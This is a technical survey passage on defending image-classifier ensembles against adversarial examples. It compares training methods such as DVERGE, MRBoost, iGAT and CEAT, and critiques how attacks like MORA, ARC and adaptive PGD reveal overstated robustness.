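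The results with adversarial training bear on the question of weighting. Because LAFED trains each member on one mixture, however many members there are, its diversity loss keeps the same weight as the ensemble grows. Zhuang and colleagues attacked hardened ensembles with 50 steps of PGD at 0.03:

| Members | DVERGE, clean | DVERGE, attacked | LAFED, clean | LAFED, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
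| 3 | 83.0% | 44.4% | 79.4% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 41.4% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 85.4% | 40.6% | 80.7% | 48.7% |

DVERGE again lost robustness with each increase in size, while LAFED did not. This supports the explanation that weighting causes DVERGE's growing loss of robustness. But LAFED also lost most of DVERGE's extra clean accuracy. LAFED's white-box figures are within about a point of those that Yang and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone (48.2%, 48.5% and 48.9%), and its clean accuracy is only one to two points higher. Zhuang and colleagues compared LAFED with TRADES ensembles, which it beat at this limit, but not with ordinary adversarial training without a diversity term.

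### Cheaper and less direct methods

If members suffer from training on too many of the same images, using fewer should do no harm. Lifeng Huang and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *FASTEN*, where robustness improved slightly when each DVERGE member trained on images distilled with just one randomly chosen other member. Robustness fell sharply when they reduced distillation from ten steps to one, so the quality of the distilled images mattered more than their number.

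FASTEN uses only two sets of distilled images per batch, each made in a single step. To improve them, it blends each new perturbation with the one it made earlier for the same image, often using a different member. Another loss term keeps each member's outputs similar on the original and perturbed images while pushing different members' outputs apart. Training was about seven times faster than with DVERGE.

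*FASTEN* also reports an independent test of DVERGE combined with PGD training. The combined method's robustness again declined as the ensemble grew, and with five or eight members it was less robust than ensembles hardened with two fast single-step methods and no diversity term. Using a strong attack during hardening did not offset the reduction in robustness from the DVERGE loss.

Other methods try to separate the members' representations. Huang, Ke and colleagues train all members simultaneously, encouraging diversity in their high-level representations and spreading out their gradients. *Diverse Knowledge Distillation (DKD)* (2020) measures how well a linear classifier can tell one member's representations from another's, and treats a wider margin between them as greater diversity.

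That measure can be high for members that rely on the same features. Adding a large constant to every activation in one network's layer, and subtracting its effect in the next layer, moves the representations far apart without changing any predictions. The same image would fool both networks equally easily. DVERGE and LAFED avoid this problem because they test members on perturbed images and count a difference only if it changes how a member classifies those images.

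## Hardening the members together

Diversity terms have often made hardened ensembles less robust. Another group of methods makes each member's adversarial training depend on the other members' mistakes. Every member still learns to label attacked images correctly, but the other members influence which attacks it trains on or how much weight each image gets.

The proper baseline for such methods is joint adversarial training with the same number of parameters and the same computation. An ensemble may beat one of its own members just because it is larger, and it may beat ADP or DVERGE just because it avoids the harm their diversity terms do.

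### Boosting the worst margin

Boosting builds an ensemble one member at a time and trains each new member mainly on the cases that the earlier ones get wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, adapt this idea to attacked images in a method called MRBoost. Let $Q$ assign a voting weight to each available classifier, and let $Q_c(x)$ be the weighted share of votes for class $c$. MRBoost aims to solve

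$$\max_Q\ \min_{(x,y),\;y'\ne y,\;\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[Q_y(x+\delta)-Q_{y'}(x+\delta)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the ensemble's margin over a wrong class $y'$. If the smallest margin over all training images, wrong classes and perturbations is positive, no attack within the limit can fool the ensemble on the training set. The problem is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the ensemble and the other chooses the attacked images.

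Zhang and colleagues prove that the solution has 100% robust accuracy on the training set if and only if, for every weighting of the attacked images, some available classifier does slightly better than chance. No boosting method can guarantee that result from a weaker condition. RobBoost, an earlier method by Abernethy and colleagues, requires a stricter condition because it counts a classifier as correct on an image only if it classifies every perturbed version correctly.

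The difference matters when the members are individually weak. Suppose an image has only three possible perturbations, and each of three two-class classifiers fails on a different one. No classifier withstands every perturbation, so RobBoost's condition is not met. MRBoost's condition is met, because however an attacker weights the perturbations, at least one has a weight of no more than a third, and the classifier that fails only on that one is right at least two thirds of the time. A majority vote of the three is always correct, with a margin of one third.

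The theoretical version of MRBoost gives each combination of image, wrong class and perturbation a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{j<t}m_j\Big)$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if member $j$ chooses the wrong class $y'$, −1 if it chooses the true class, and 0 otherwise. Member $t$ then minimises its error under these weights. After $T$ rounds, the worst margin is within a constant divided by $\sqrt T$ of the best possible one. The constant grows with the number of pixel values, however. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the guaranteed gap shrinks to 1 only after hundreds of millions of rounds, and the experiments use five.

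Neural networks need a smooth loss in place of the vote count. The margin cross-entropy (MCE) loss adds a second term to the usual one:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MCE}}(z,y,y')=\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(z,y)+\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(-z,y')$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits. Reversing their signs makes the second term small when the wrong class has the lowest logit. If the true class has a logit of 2 and two wrong classes have logits of 1.5 and −3, the ordinary loss is 0.48. The second term is 4.52 for the wrong class at 1.5 and 0.02 for the one at −3, so training pushes hardest against the first. The practical method averages the second term over all the wrong classes, and that average is lowest when their logits are equal. MCE therefore pulls every member towards the same even spread over the wrong classes, whereas ADP gives each member a different spread.

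Training proceeds as follows:

1. Start the new member from the previous member's weights, or from random ones.
2. For each batch, run PGD against the summed logits of all the members so far, including the new one.
3. Update only the new member, using the MCE loss on its own outputs.
4. After 100 passes through the data, fix its weights and start the next member.

Zhang and colleagues compared five boosted ResNet-18 networks with five trained jointly and with a single ResNet-152, which has slightly more parameters than five ResNet-18s combined (58 million versus 56 million). They tested all of them on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

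| Model | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training | 82.06% | 50.95% |
| One ResNet-152 | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| Five ResNet-18s, hardened jointly | 82.61% | 51.73% |
| Five, boosted with cross-entropy | 85.81% | 52.52% |
| Five, boosted with MCE (MRBoost) | 86.16% | 54.42% |

MRBoost beats joint training by 2.7 points under attack and 3.6 on clean images. Comparing it with the row that uses ordinary cross-entropy, a variant of RobBoost, helps separate the effects of boosting and the loss. Building the ensemble in sequence accounts for most of the gain in clean accuracy but only 0.8 points of robustness, and switching the loss to MCE adds another 1.9. MCE also raised the accuracy of single wide residual networks under AutoAttack by 0.2 to 2.0 points, depending on the training method. The experiments do not include five networks trained jointly with MCE, so they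 do not show how much boosting adds when the baseline has the better loss.

Diversity seems to explain little. Starting each member from the previous member's weights should make the members more alike than starting each from random weights, yet the ensemble with copied weights was slightly more robust (54.42% against 54.13%).

The comparison also gives MRBoost more computation. In round $t$, each attack step passes through $t$ networks, so the attacks over five rounds require three times as many network passes as those in joint training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that longer training would not have helped the jointly trained networks.

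They tested the boosted ensembles only with PGD, although their own results for single networks show that PGD can overstate robustness. One network, trained with GAIR, scored 58.99% under PGD but 44.04% under AutoAttack. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) comments that a margin-boosting method, probably this one, did no better than earlier ensemble defences.

### Sharing out attacks on the ensemble

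In joint training, every member learns from every attack on the ensemble. Yian Deng and Tingting Mu propose interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*. iGAT instead gives each attacked image to one member, usually one that already handles it well.

Their argument starts from pairs of training images that belong to different classes but lie close together. Hardening makes a network's outputs change slowly as the input changes, so a hardened network that labels one image of such a pair correctly tends to give the other the same label. Two networks can do better than one if they choose opposite labels for the pair. Each is then confident about the image it gets right and less confident about the one it gets wrong, so their average can label both correctly.

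Let $p$ be the probability that a network gets a given image of the pair right in this way. Deng and Mu derive the expected errors

$$r_1=1-p+\tfrac12p^2,\qquad r_2=1-3p^2+3p^3-\tfrac34p^4$$

for one network and for an ensemble of two, and the ensemble has the lower error if $p$ exceeds 0.425. The formula for $r_1$ treats success on the two images as independent, although the proof shows that a single network cannot get both right. At $p=0.5$, a network always gets exactly one image right, so its error should be 50%, but the formula gives 62.5%. The conclusion survives the correction. Two independent networks would favour opposite images half the time and make no errors on those pairs, so their average error would be 25%.

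The theorem supports hardened ensembles less strongly than it may seem to. It concerns fixed images, whereas an attacker would search for a perturbation that makes both networks favour the wrong class. It also compares two networks with a single network of the same kind, which has half as many parameters as the pair, so it does not separate the effect of diversity from that of capacity.

iGAT continues the training of an existing ensemble:

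1. Attack the averaged output with PGD.
2. For each attacked image, rank the $N$ members by the probability they give the true class.
3. Assign the image to one member at random, choosing the member of rank $r$ with probability $2^{N-r}/(2^N-1)$.
4. Train each member on its assigned images, and keep the ensemble's original loss.

In an ensemble of eight, the best member for an image gets it about half the time, the second best a quarter of the time, and the worst 0.4% of the time. The full objective is

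$$L_E+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^N L_i+\beta L_R$$

where $L_E$ is the original loss and $L_i$ is member $i$'s cross-entropy on its assigned images. $L_R$ is meant to protect against the weakest member. When the ensemble is wrong, it equals

$$-\log\Big(1-\max_{c,i}\,p_{i,c}(x)\Big)$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the probability that member $i$ gives class $c$. When the ensemble is right, it is zero. Deng and Mu describe the term as lowering the probability of the worst wrong prediction, but the formula takes the maximum over all classes, including the true one. If three members give the true class 0.9, 0.15 and 0.15 in a two-class problem, the ensemble is wrong, and the formula penalises the one member that was right.

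They applied iGAT to ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks trained with ADP, DVERGE, CLDL or Synergy-of-Experts (SoE). CLDL encourages diversity in both predictions and gradients. SoE trains members so that at least one classifies each attacked image correctly, and gives each member an extra output that estimates how reliable it is. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy when the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

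| Original method | Clean, before | Clean, with iGAT | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, with iGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoE | 82.19% | 81.05% | 32.68% | 34.50% |
| CLDL | 84.15% | 85.05% | 37.04% | 37.14% |
| DVERGE | 85.12% | 85.48% | 39.20% | 39.48% |

Only ADP gained much more than this, almost five points. The paper's headline improvement of up to 17% is the ADP ensemble's relative gain under 20 steps of PGD, from 39.63% to 46.27%.

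An ablation on the ADP ensemble, also under PGD, shows how the parts contribute:

| Version of iGAT | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Images go mostly to the worst member | 82.45% | 41.31% |
| Images go to a random member | 83.05% | 42.60% |
| Images always go to the best member | 83.51% | 44.21% |
| Usual rule, without $L_R$ | 83.45% | 42.32% |
| Full method | 84.96% | 46.25% |

Even the worst allocation improved on the original ensemble, so part of the gain comes from further training on attacks against the whole ensemble. Specialisation added 3.7 points over random allocation, which is the best evidence that dividing the attacks among members helps. But the ablation omits the most relevant alternative, in which every member trains on every attack.

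Other work suggests that this alternative would be hard to beat. Huang and colleagues reported 50.7% under AutoAttack for eight ResNet-20 networks trained with TRADES and no diversity term. The best iGAT ensemble reached 40.36%, although its clean accuracy was seven points higher. iGAT may mostly be correcting weaknesses left by the ensembles' original training.

### Learning from the other members' disagreements

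*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which keeps all the attacked images for every member but weights them differently. CEAT trains an ensemble whose members make predictions together, whereas the similarly named method of Tramèr and colleagues trains a single model.

The idea is easiest to see in a vote of three. If members $b$ and $c$ agree about an image, member $a$ cannot change the result. If one is right and the other wrong, $a$ decides it. CEAT therefore makes $a$ pay more attention to images on which $b$ and $c$ disagree. Let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the probabilities they give the true class of an attacked image $\tilde x$, and let $h'_b$ and $h'_c$ be the same probabilities for the clean image $x$. Member $a$ minimises

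$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\tilde x)+\lambda e^{\lambda|h'_b-h'_c|}\,\|f_a(x)-y\|^2+\mu e^{\mu|h_b-h_c|}\,\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\|^2$$

The second term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the third rewards outputs that change little under attack. With $\mu=5$, if $b$ and $c$ give the true class 0.9 and 0.2 on an image, that image has about 33 times as much weight in the third term as one on which they agree exactly.

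Each training step attacks the averaged ensemble with PGD, computes the disagreements between members, and updates each member by gradient descent on its own loss with its own optimiser. The other members therefore cannot lower a member's loss, whereas they can in joint training on the combined output.

Li and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. FASTEN was the most robust of the six earlier methods they compared.

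| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 51.44% | 47.71% |
| CEAT, λ = 5, μ = 1 | 89.14% | 52.07% | 46.74% |
| CEAT, λ = 1, μ = 5 | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

The ablation shows that disagreement contributes little to this lead. Without any of CEAT's added terms, members trained on attacks against the whole ensemble had 85.51% clean accuracy and 56.36% accuracy under PGD. Adding the two extra terms without disagreement weights raised accuracy under PGD to 58.43%, and adding the weights raised it to 59.25%. Of the 7.8 points between FASTEN and CEAT, about 4.9 come from the basic training procedure, 2.1 from the extra terms and 0.8 from the weights.

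Even the 0.8 may come from the strength of the extra terms rather than from disagreement, since the exponential weights are never below 1 and removing them weakens those terms overall. Li and colleagues did not try shuffling the weights among the images, which would have kept the average weight the same and removed only the information about which images the other members disagree on.

They give AutoAttack results only for the full method. Its lead over FASTEN shrinks from 7.8 points under PGD to 4.0 under AutoAttack. Raising $\mu$ improved accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack, so some of the gain under PGD probably comes from making that attack less effective. The full method's 51.75% is close to the 52.0% that Huang and colleagues measured for a hardened ensemble of three with no diversity term.

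Li and colleagues also added their weighted terms to the earlier methods. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in every case, from 34.70% to 44.15% for GAL and from 47.71% to 48.57% for FASTEN. None of these combinations matched CEAT alone, which again suggests that the earlier diversity terms were limiting the ensembles' robustness.

### Other sources of variety in 2026

Sadig and colleagues make the members differ by varying the training noise, and two other methods from 2026 make them differ in other ways. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) trains each classifier on a different subset of the input features and sums the probabilities from a randomly chosen group of classifiers at test time. This is meant to make an attacker cross several independently trained decision boundaries, but independent training does not ensure that the boundaries are far apart.

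*AdROD* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of other networks, to create an ensemble of object detectors for self-driving cars. Its ablation separates variety in the members' weights from variety in the functions they compute. An attack on stop signs succeeded 61.3% of the time with variety only in weights, 49.8% with variety only in functions, and 19.5% with both. Variety in weights alone may have given the least protection because networks with different weights can still behave alike. Beyond ten members, adding more brought diminishing gains and slightly reduced accuracy on unattacked images.

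### Mixing a standard and a hardened network

An ensemble can also combine members with different jobs. In *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a standard network supplies accuracy on clean images and a hardened one supplies robustness. Neither needs further training. The mixture's probability for class $c$ is

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_c(x)+\alpha\,h_c(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1$$

where $g$ is the standard network and $h$ the hardened one. Bai and colleagues replace the standard network's probabilities with a full vote of 1 for its top class. An attacker can almost always turn that vote to a wrong class, so the hardened network has to outweigh it. It does so if its probability for the true class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

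With $\alpha=0.6$, the required margin is 0.67. If the hardened network gives an attacked cat 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the standard network votes "dog", the mixture gives "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.46. On a clean cat, the hardened network might wrongly give "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.35. The standard network's correct vote then fixes the error, and the mixture gives "cat" 0.61 and "dog" 0.27.

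This works because hardened networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images. MixedNUTS widens that difference by changing the hardened network's logits:

$$u=\mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z)+c\big),\qquad z'=s\,|u|^p\,\operatorname{sgn}(u)$$

LN rescales the logits to mean zero and variance one. The GELU function pushes low values towards zero, and a power $p$ above 1 enlarges the gaps between high ones. To choose the constants $s$, $p$ and $c$, Bai and colleagues first attack the hardened network and save its outputs on the attacked images it still classifies correctly. For each of 512 combinations, they set the required margin so that about 98.5% of these correct answers exceed it. They pick the combination that lets the fewest mistakes on clean images exceed its required margin. That margin determines $\alpha$.

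They evaluated the mixture with a version of AutoAttack adapted to get around the standard network's all-or-nothing vote. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than the hardened network's, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. On CIFAR-10, it removed 28.5% of the errors on clean images and added 4.7% to the errors under attack. On ImageNet, it removed 12.1% of the clean errors and added 2.6% to the errors under attack.

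The two members differ greatly, but the mixture is slightly less robust than its hardened member alone. The gain in clean accuracy comes from relying on each member in the right cases. The mixture's size does not seem to explain the gain, because Bai and colleagues also used TRADES to train a larger network that matched the mixture's parameters and computation, and it did no better than the smaller one. They suspect that the training schedule did not suit the larger network, so this baseline may be weaker than it could be.

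*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar mixture from two larger systems, one standard and one hardened, and trains them together. Each system contains several expert networks and a router that weights them for each image. The hardened system has an added loss term that keeps the output of the router's second choice stable under attack, in case the attack makes the router switch to it. This raised accuracy under 50 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 from 53.74% to 69.09%, an implausibly large gain for ResNet-18 experts. An undefended version of the system had 52.54% accuracy under PGD but 14.25% under AutoAttack, so PGD is a poor measure of this design's robustness.

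### Ensembles and single networks of equal size

Few studies compare a hardened ensemble with one larger hardened network, and their results conflict. Grefenstette and colleagues found that two jointly hardened networks beat one network of double size by five points. They concluded that adding small models is a better use of extra parameters than enlarging one model, but left open whether this holds as the number of models grows. In MRBoost's tests, five jointly hardened ResNet-18 networks were 0.6 points less robust than a single ResNet-152 and only 0.8 points more robust than a single ResNet-18.

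*ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* (2018) also found little benefit from plain ensembles. On CIFAR-10, one hardened ResNet-20 had 75.11% clean accuracy, two hardened separately had 74.96%, and two hardened jointly had 75.75%. Robust accuracy hardly improved either. When the researchers added random noise inside the networks, the pair reached 80.34% on clean images and was more robust than a single wide network with more parameters. The plain pair had the same number of networks, so the noise must account for most of that improvement.

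More members can also make up for weaker hardening. *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020) reports that an ensemble of eight models hardened at a perturbation limit of 0.22 matched the robust accuracy of a single model hardened at 0.5, with 6.4% higher accuracy on clean images. But the ensemble was eight times as large, and a single network of that size might have achieved the same result.

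Single networks also hold the best published results on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a very large wide residual network, WideResNet-94-16, in first place. Bunzel found that the most robust model reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, more than 20 points above CEAT's result with three small networks. That gap is partly due to differences in size and training, so it does not show that ensembling is a mistake. But it does show that improving a single network can add much more robustness, and that a gain of one or two points over a small baseline is little evidence of the value of diversity.

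## Attacks built for ensembles and random choice of member

A weak attack can also produce a gain of one or two points, and ordinary iterative attacks are especially weak against ensembles. They follow the gradient of the ensemble's combined output, which can be a poor guide to the perturbations that fool it.

### How the combined gradient misleads an attack

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities of two members in a two-class problem. Let $k_m$ be member $m$'s margin, the true class's logit minus the other's. The gradient of the mean probability of the true class is

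$$\nabla\bar p_y=\tfrac12\sum_{m=1}^{2}p_m(1-p_m)\,\nabla k_m,\qquad p_m=\frac1{1+e^{-k_m}}$$

With margins of 20 and 1, the factors $p_m(1-p_m)$ are about $2\times10^{-9}$ and 0.2, so PGD almost exclusively lowers the second member's margin. Suppose it lowers that margin to −5. The second member is now wrong, but the mean probability of the true class is still 0.503, so the ensemble is still right. The second member's factor is also still three million times the first's, so PGD keeps lowering the margin of a member that is already wrong. To change the ensemble's decision through the second member alone, it would have to bring that margin below −20. The first member might be easy to fool, because a large margin can also fall quickly as the image changes, but its softmax output has saturated, so its gradient is too small to guide the attack.

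Averaging logits avoids the saturation, but the member with the largest logit gradients dominates the attack, even when the others would be easier to fool.

Gradients can also cancel. If brightening a pixel raises one member's loss as much as it lowers another's, the average gradient at that pixel is zero, although changing it in either direction would help fool one of them. GAL trains members to have opposing gradients, which makes this more likely.

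### Reweighting the members

MORA, the model-reweighing attack of Yu and colleagues, gives each member a weight that reflects how much a change in its margin would change the ensemble's. In a problem with several classes, the margin is the lead over the strongest wrong class. A member that is already wrong gets a weight of zero. When the ensemble averages logits, the remaining members all get the same weight. When it averages probabilities, each remaining member gets

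$$w_m=\frac1M\,s_{\hat y}\,(1+s_y-s_{\hat y})$$

where $s_y$ and $s_{\hat y}$ are its probabilities for the true class and the strongest wrong class. For a majority vote, MORA first divides the logits by 0.1, which pushes each member's probabilities close to a vote for one class while keeping them differentiable.

The attack then maximises

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\Big(\lambda\,N\big(\textstyle\sum_m w_m z_m\big)+(1-\lambda)\,N(z_E),\;y\Big),\qquad N(z)=\frac{z}{z_y-z_{\hat y}}$$

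Here $z_m$ is a member's logits, $z_E$ is the ensemble's output, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The function $N$ divides an output by its own margin. MORA treats the weights and these divisors as constants when it computes the gradient.

In the two-member example, the second member's weight drops to zero once that member misclassifies the input. The first member has a tiny weight, but it is the only one left in the sum, and dividing by the margin brings its logits back to a normal scale. The attack then gets a usable gradient for the first member, which PGD had ignored.

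The full version of MORA takes up to 1,400 steps, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack, and some of MORA's steps are aimed at particular wrong classes. Yu and colleagues found that, without reweighting, the attack progressed faster at first but improved little after about ten steps.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 for ensembles that average probabilities and were trained without adversarial training. The "original test" column gives the figures that the methods' designers reported or Yu and colleagues reproduced.

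| Ensemble | Original test | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 29.1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP, 8 members | 20.2% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL, 3 members | 19.5% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GAL, 8 members | 56.3% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 47.4% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| TRS, 3 members | 19.7% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
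| TRS, 8 members | 23.6% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

AutoAttack overstated accuracy by ten points for the eight-member GAL ensemble and by five for the three-member DVERGE ensemble. The eight-member DVERGE ensemble held up well, so weak attacks alone do not explain its robustness at this small limit. At a limit of 0.02, still well below the usual 8/255, MORA reduced the accuracy of most of the ensembles to zero or nearly zero.

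The TRS figures are weak evidence against the method because Yu and colleagues had to train their own TRS ensembles, which reached only 69% to 73% accuracy on clean images, compared with 86.7% in the original paper.

The combining rule affected both robustness and how much earlier tests overstated it. When the three-member DVERGE ensemble averaged logits instead of probabilities, its accuracy under MORA rose from 25.3% to 36.8%, and the overstatement shrank from 22 points to 1.5. Voting was usually the least robust rule, although an attacker must fool at least half the members. With averaging, MORA could succeed when only three of eight members were wrong, or two if the ensemble averaged logits, because a few high-confidence errors can outweigh more numerous low-confidence correct answers.

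### MORA against hardened ensembles

The only hardened ensembles in Yu and colleagues' comparison combined DVERGE with adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy at a limit of 0.03.

| Members | Average, PGD | Average, AutoAttack | Average, MORA | Vote, PGD | Vote, AutoAttack | Vote, MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.9% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 55.4% | 40.0% | 38.2% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 40.9% | 40.8% | 44.3% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
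| 8 | 40.6% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 37.2% | 35.5% | 34.0% |

For hardened ensembles that averaged probabilities, AutoAttack and MORA gave results within about 0.1 points of each other. Adversarial training seems to have removed most of the gradient problems that made the other ensembles hard to test. But PGD's result was still off by 17 points when three hardened members voted, so even a hardened ensemble needs a specialised attack if its combining rule has no useful gradient.

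Larger ensembles were less robust, as in the original DVERGE experiments. Yu and colleagues conclude that ensemble defences may harm robustness when combined with adversarial training. Their table supports this only for DVERGE, whose diversity loss gains weight with every added member. It includes no hardened ensembles trained without that loss for comparison.

### Intermediate layers as members

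A single network can also supply all the members. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble everything everywhere, a defence that feeds one network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, attaches a small classifier to each of several intermediate layers, and combines the classifiers' logits. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 without adversarial training. Attacks on the network also produced changes to the image that looked like the target class, as they often do with hardened networks.

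The combining rule, CrossMax, limits the influence of any one layer. It first shifts each layer's logits so that the layer's top class scores 0. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score any layer gave that class. Finally, it takes each class's third-highest score across the layers.

A smaller example with three layers shows how CrossMax limits the influence of one extreme layer. One layer scores "dog" 50 above "cat", and the other two score "cat" 2 above "dog". After the shifts, the "cat" scores are 0, 0 and −50, and the "dog" scores are 0, −2 and −2. CrossMax here takes the second-highest score for each class, which is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so "cat" wins. With a simple average, "dog" would have won because of the one extreme layer.

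Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that both CrossMax and the random changes to the image masked the gradients. The randomness made the loss surface extremely spiky. CrossMax probably adds to the problem because each class's score depends on only a few of the layers' outputs, and a small change in the image can change which outputs those are.

They also ran a test that could have exposed the weak evaluation before anyone designed a better attack. They replaced the network's final layer with one trained so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find one for every image, but the original evaluation's attack did so for only 60%.

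In their own attack, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and applied the resulting perturbations to the real defence. They then averaged gradients over several random versions of the image, took a few more steps against the defence with CrossMax restored, and repeated that last stage several times. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255 as they added each part of the attack.

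| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on the plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further steps with CrossMax | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Several restarts | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported higher figures for larger models and for versions with adversarial training, but had not released those models, so the re-test does not cover them. It does show that the version without adversarial training had almost no robustness, and that recognisable perturbations were not proof of robustness.

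### Choosing a member at random

An ensemble can pick one member at random for each query instead of combining its members' outputs. The attacker must then choose a perturbation without knowing which member will classify it. If two members are equally likely and no perturbation fools both, an attack can succeed at most half the time, even when each member is vulnerable. Random choice also takes little computation, since only one network runs per query.

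Pinot and co-authors gave this idea a game-theoretic basis in 2020. They argued that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one is more robust, at least against an attacker with a deterministic strategy. Meunier and co-authors later removed that restriction on the attacker. The result shows a better mixture exists, but a training method still has to find one.

For two equally likely members, the error rate under the best possible attack is

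$$\tfrac12\big[\Pr(\text{at least one member is vulnerable})+\Pr(\text{one perturbation fools both})\big]$$

A member's error rate here is the share of images on which some allowed perturbation fools it. The mixture's error rate can't exceed the average of its two members' rates or fall below half the weaker member's rate. If each member fails on 50% of images, the mixture fails between 25% and 50% of the time. The mixture can beat the stronger member only if the weaker member's error rate is less than twice the stronger's, so adding a much weaker member is unlikely to help.

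Random choice also loses the protection that averaging sometimes provides. In the earlier example of two networks that weighted the same two features differently, no allowed attack fooled the average, but a random choice between them would fail half the time. These error rates are averages per query. If an attacker can submit the same image ten times, a perturbation that fools one of two members has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

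Some papers present hidden gradients as an advantage of randomness. In *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained $M$ copies of a network with $L$ layers and built each test network by drawing every layer from a random copy, which gives $M^L$ possible networks. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.01, they reported 70.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 36.4% for an undefended network. But they attacked one sampled network and measured accuracy on ten others, so this was closer to a transfer test than a white-box one. Attacking fifteen sampled networks lowered accuracy to 60.2%. PGD also took only ten steps, each one tenth of the limit, the same schedule that had overstated ADP's robustness.

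### Why averaging the loss fails

The usual white-box attack on a random mixture is adaptive PGD, which maximises the members' average loss, weighted by how often the ensemble picks each one. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag prove that this attack can miss a successful perturbation even when the members are linear. In their example, two equally likely members have opposite weights and the same margin on the clean image. Their gradients cancel, so the attack never leaves the clean image, although a perturbation in either direction would fool one member. The failure depends on this exact cancellation, which a random starting point would usually break.

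A different pair of members shows a failure that a better starting point cannot fix. Let two linear members have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a margin of 1 each, with an ℓ2 limit of 1.2. The perturbation (−1.2, 0) fools the first member, so the true accuracy under attack is at most 50%. But the average loss is highest at (−0.85, −0.85), midway between the two directions, where both members are still correct. Adaptive PGD would therefore report 100% accuracy, and a more thorough search would only bring it closer to this perturbation. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments, ten random restarts made adaptive PGD slightly less effective, raising the measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%.

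Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble picks most often:

1. Estimate the shortest distance to the member's decision boundary and the direction of that shortest path.
2. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool the member, if it is within reach, and rescale the result to the permitted length.
3. Keep the new perturbation only if it does not raise the ensemble's expected accuracy.

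On the pair above, ARC reaches the 50%. When the members are linear and all classify the clean image correctly, ARC always finds a successful perturbation if one exists, though it may not find the most damaging one. For deep networks, ARC treats each member as linear near the current image and repeats the procedure in small steps.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC to re-test boosted adversarial training (BAT), which Pinot and co-authors had proposed for building random mixtures. BAT hardens one network in the usual way and trains a second on attacks made with the first. The table gives robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ limits.

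| Dataset and network | Hardened network alone, PGD | BAT pair, adaptive PGD | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

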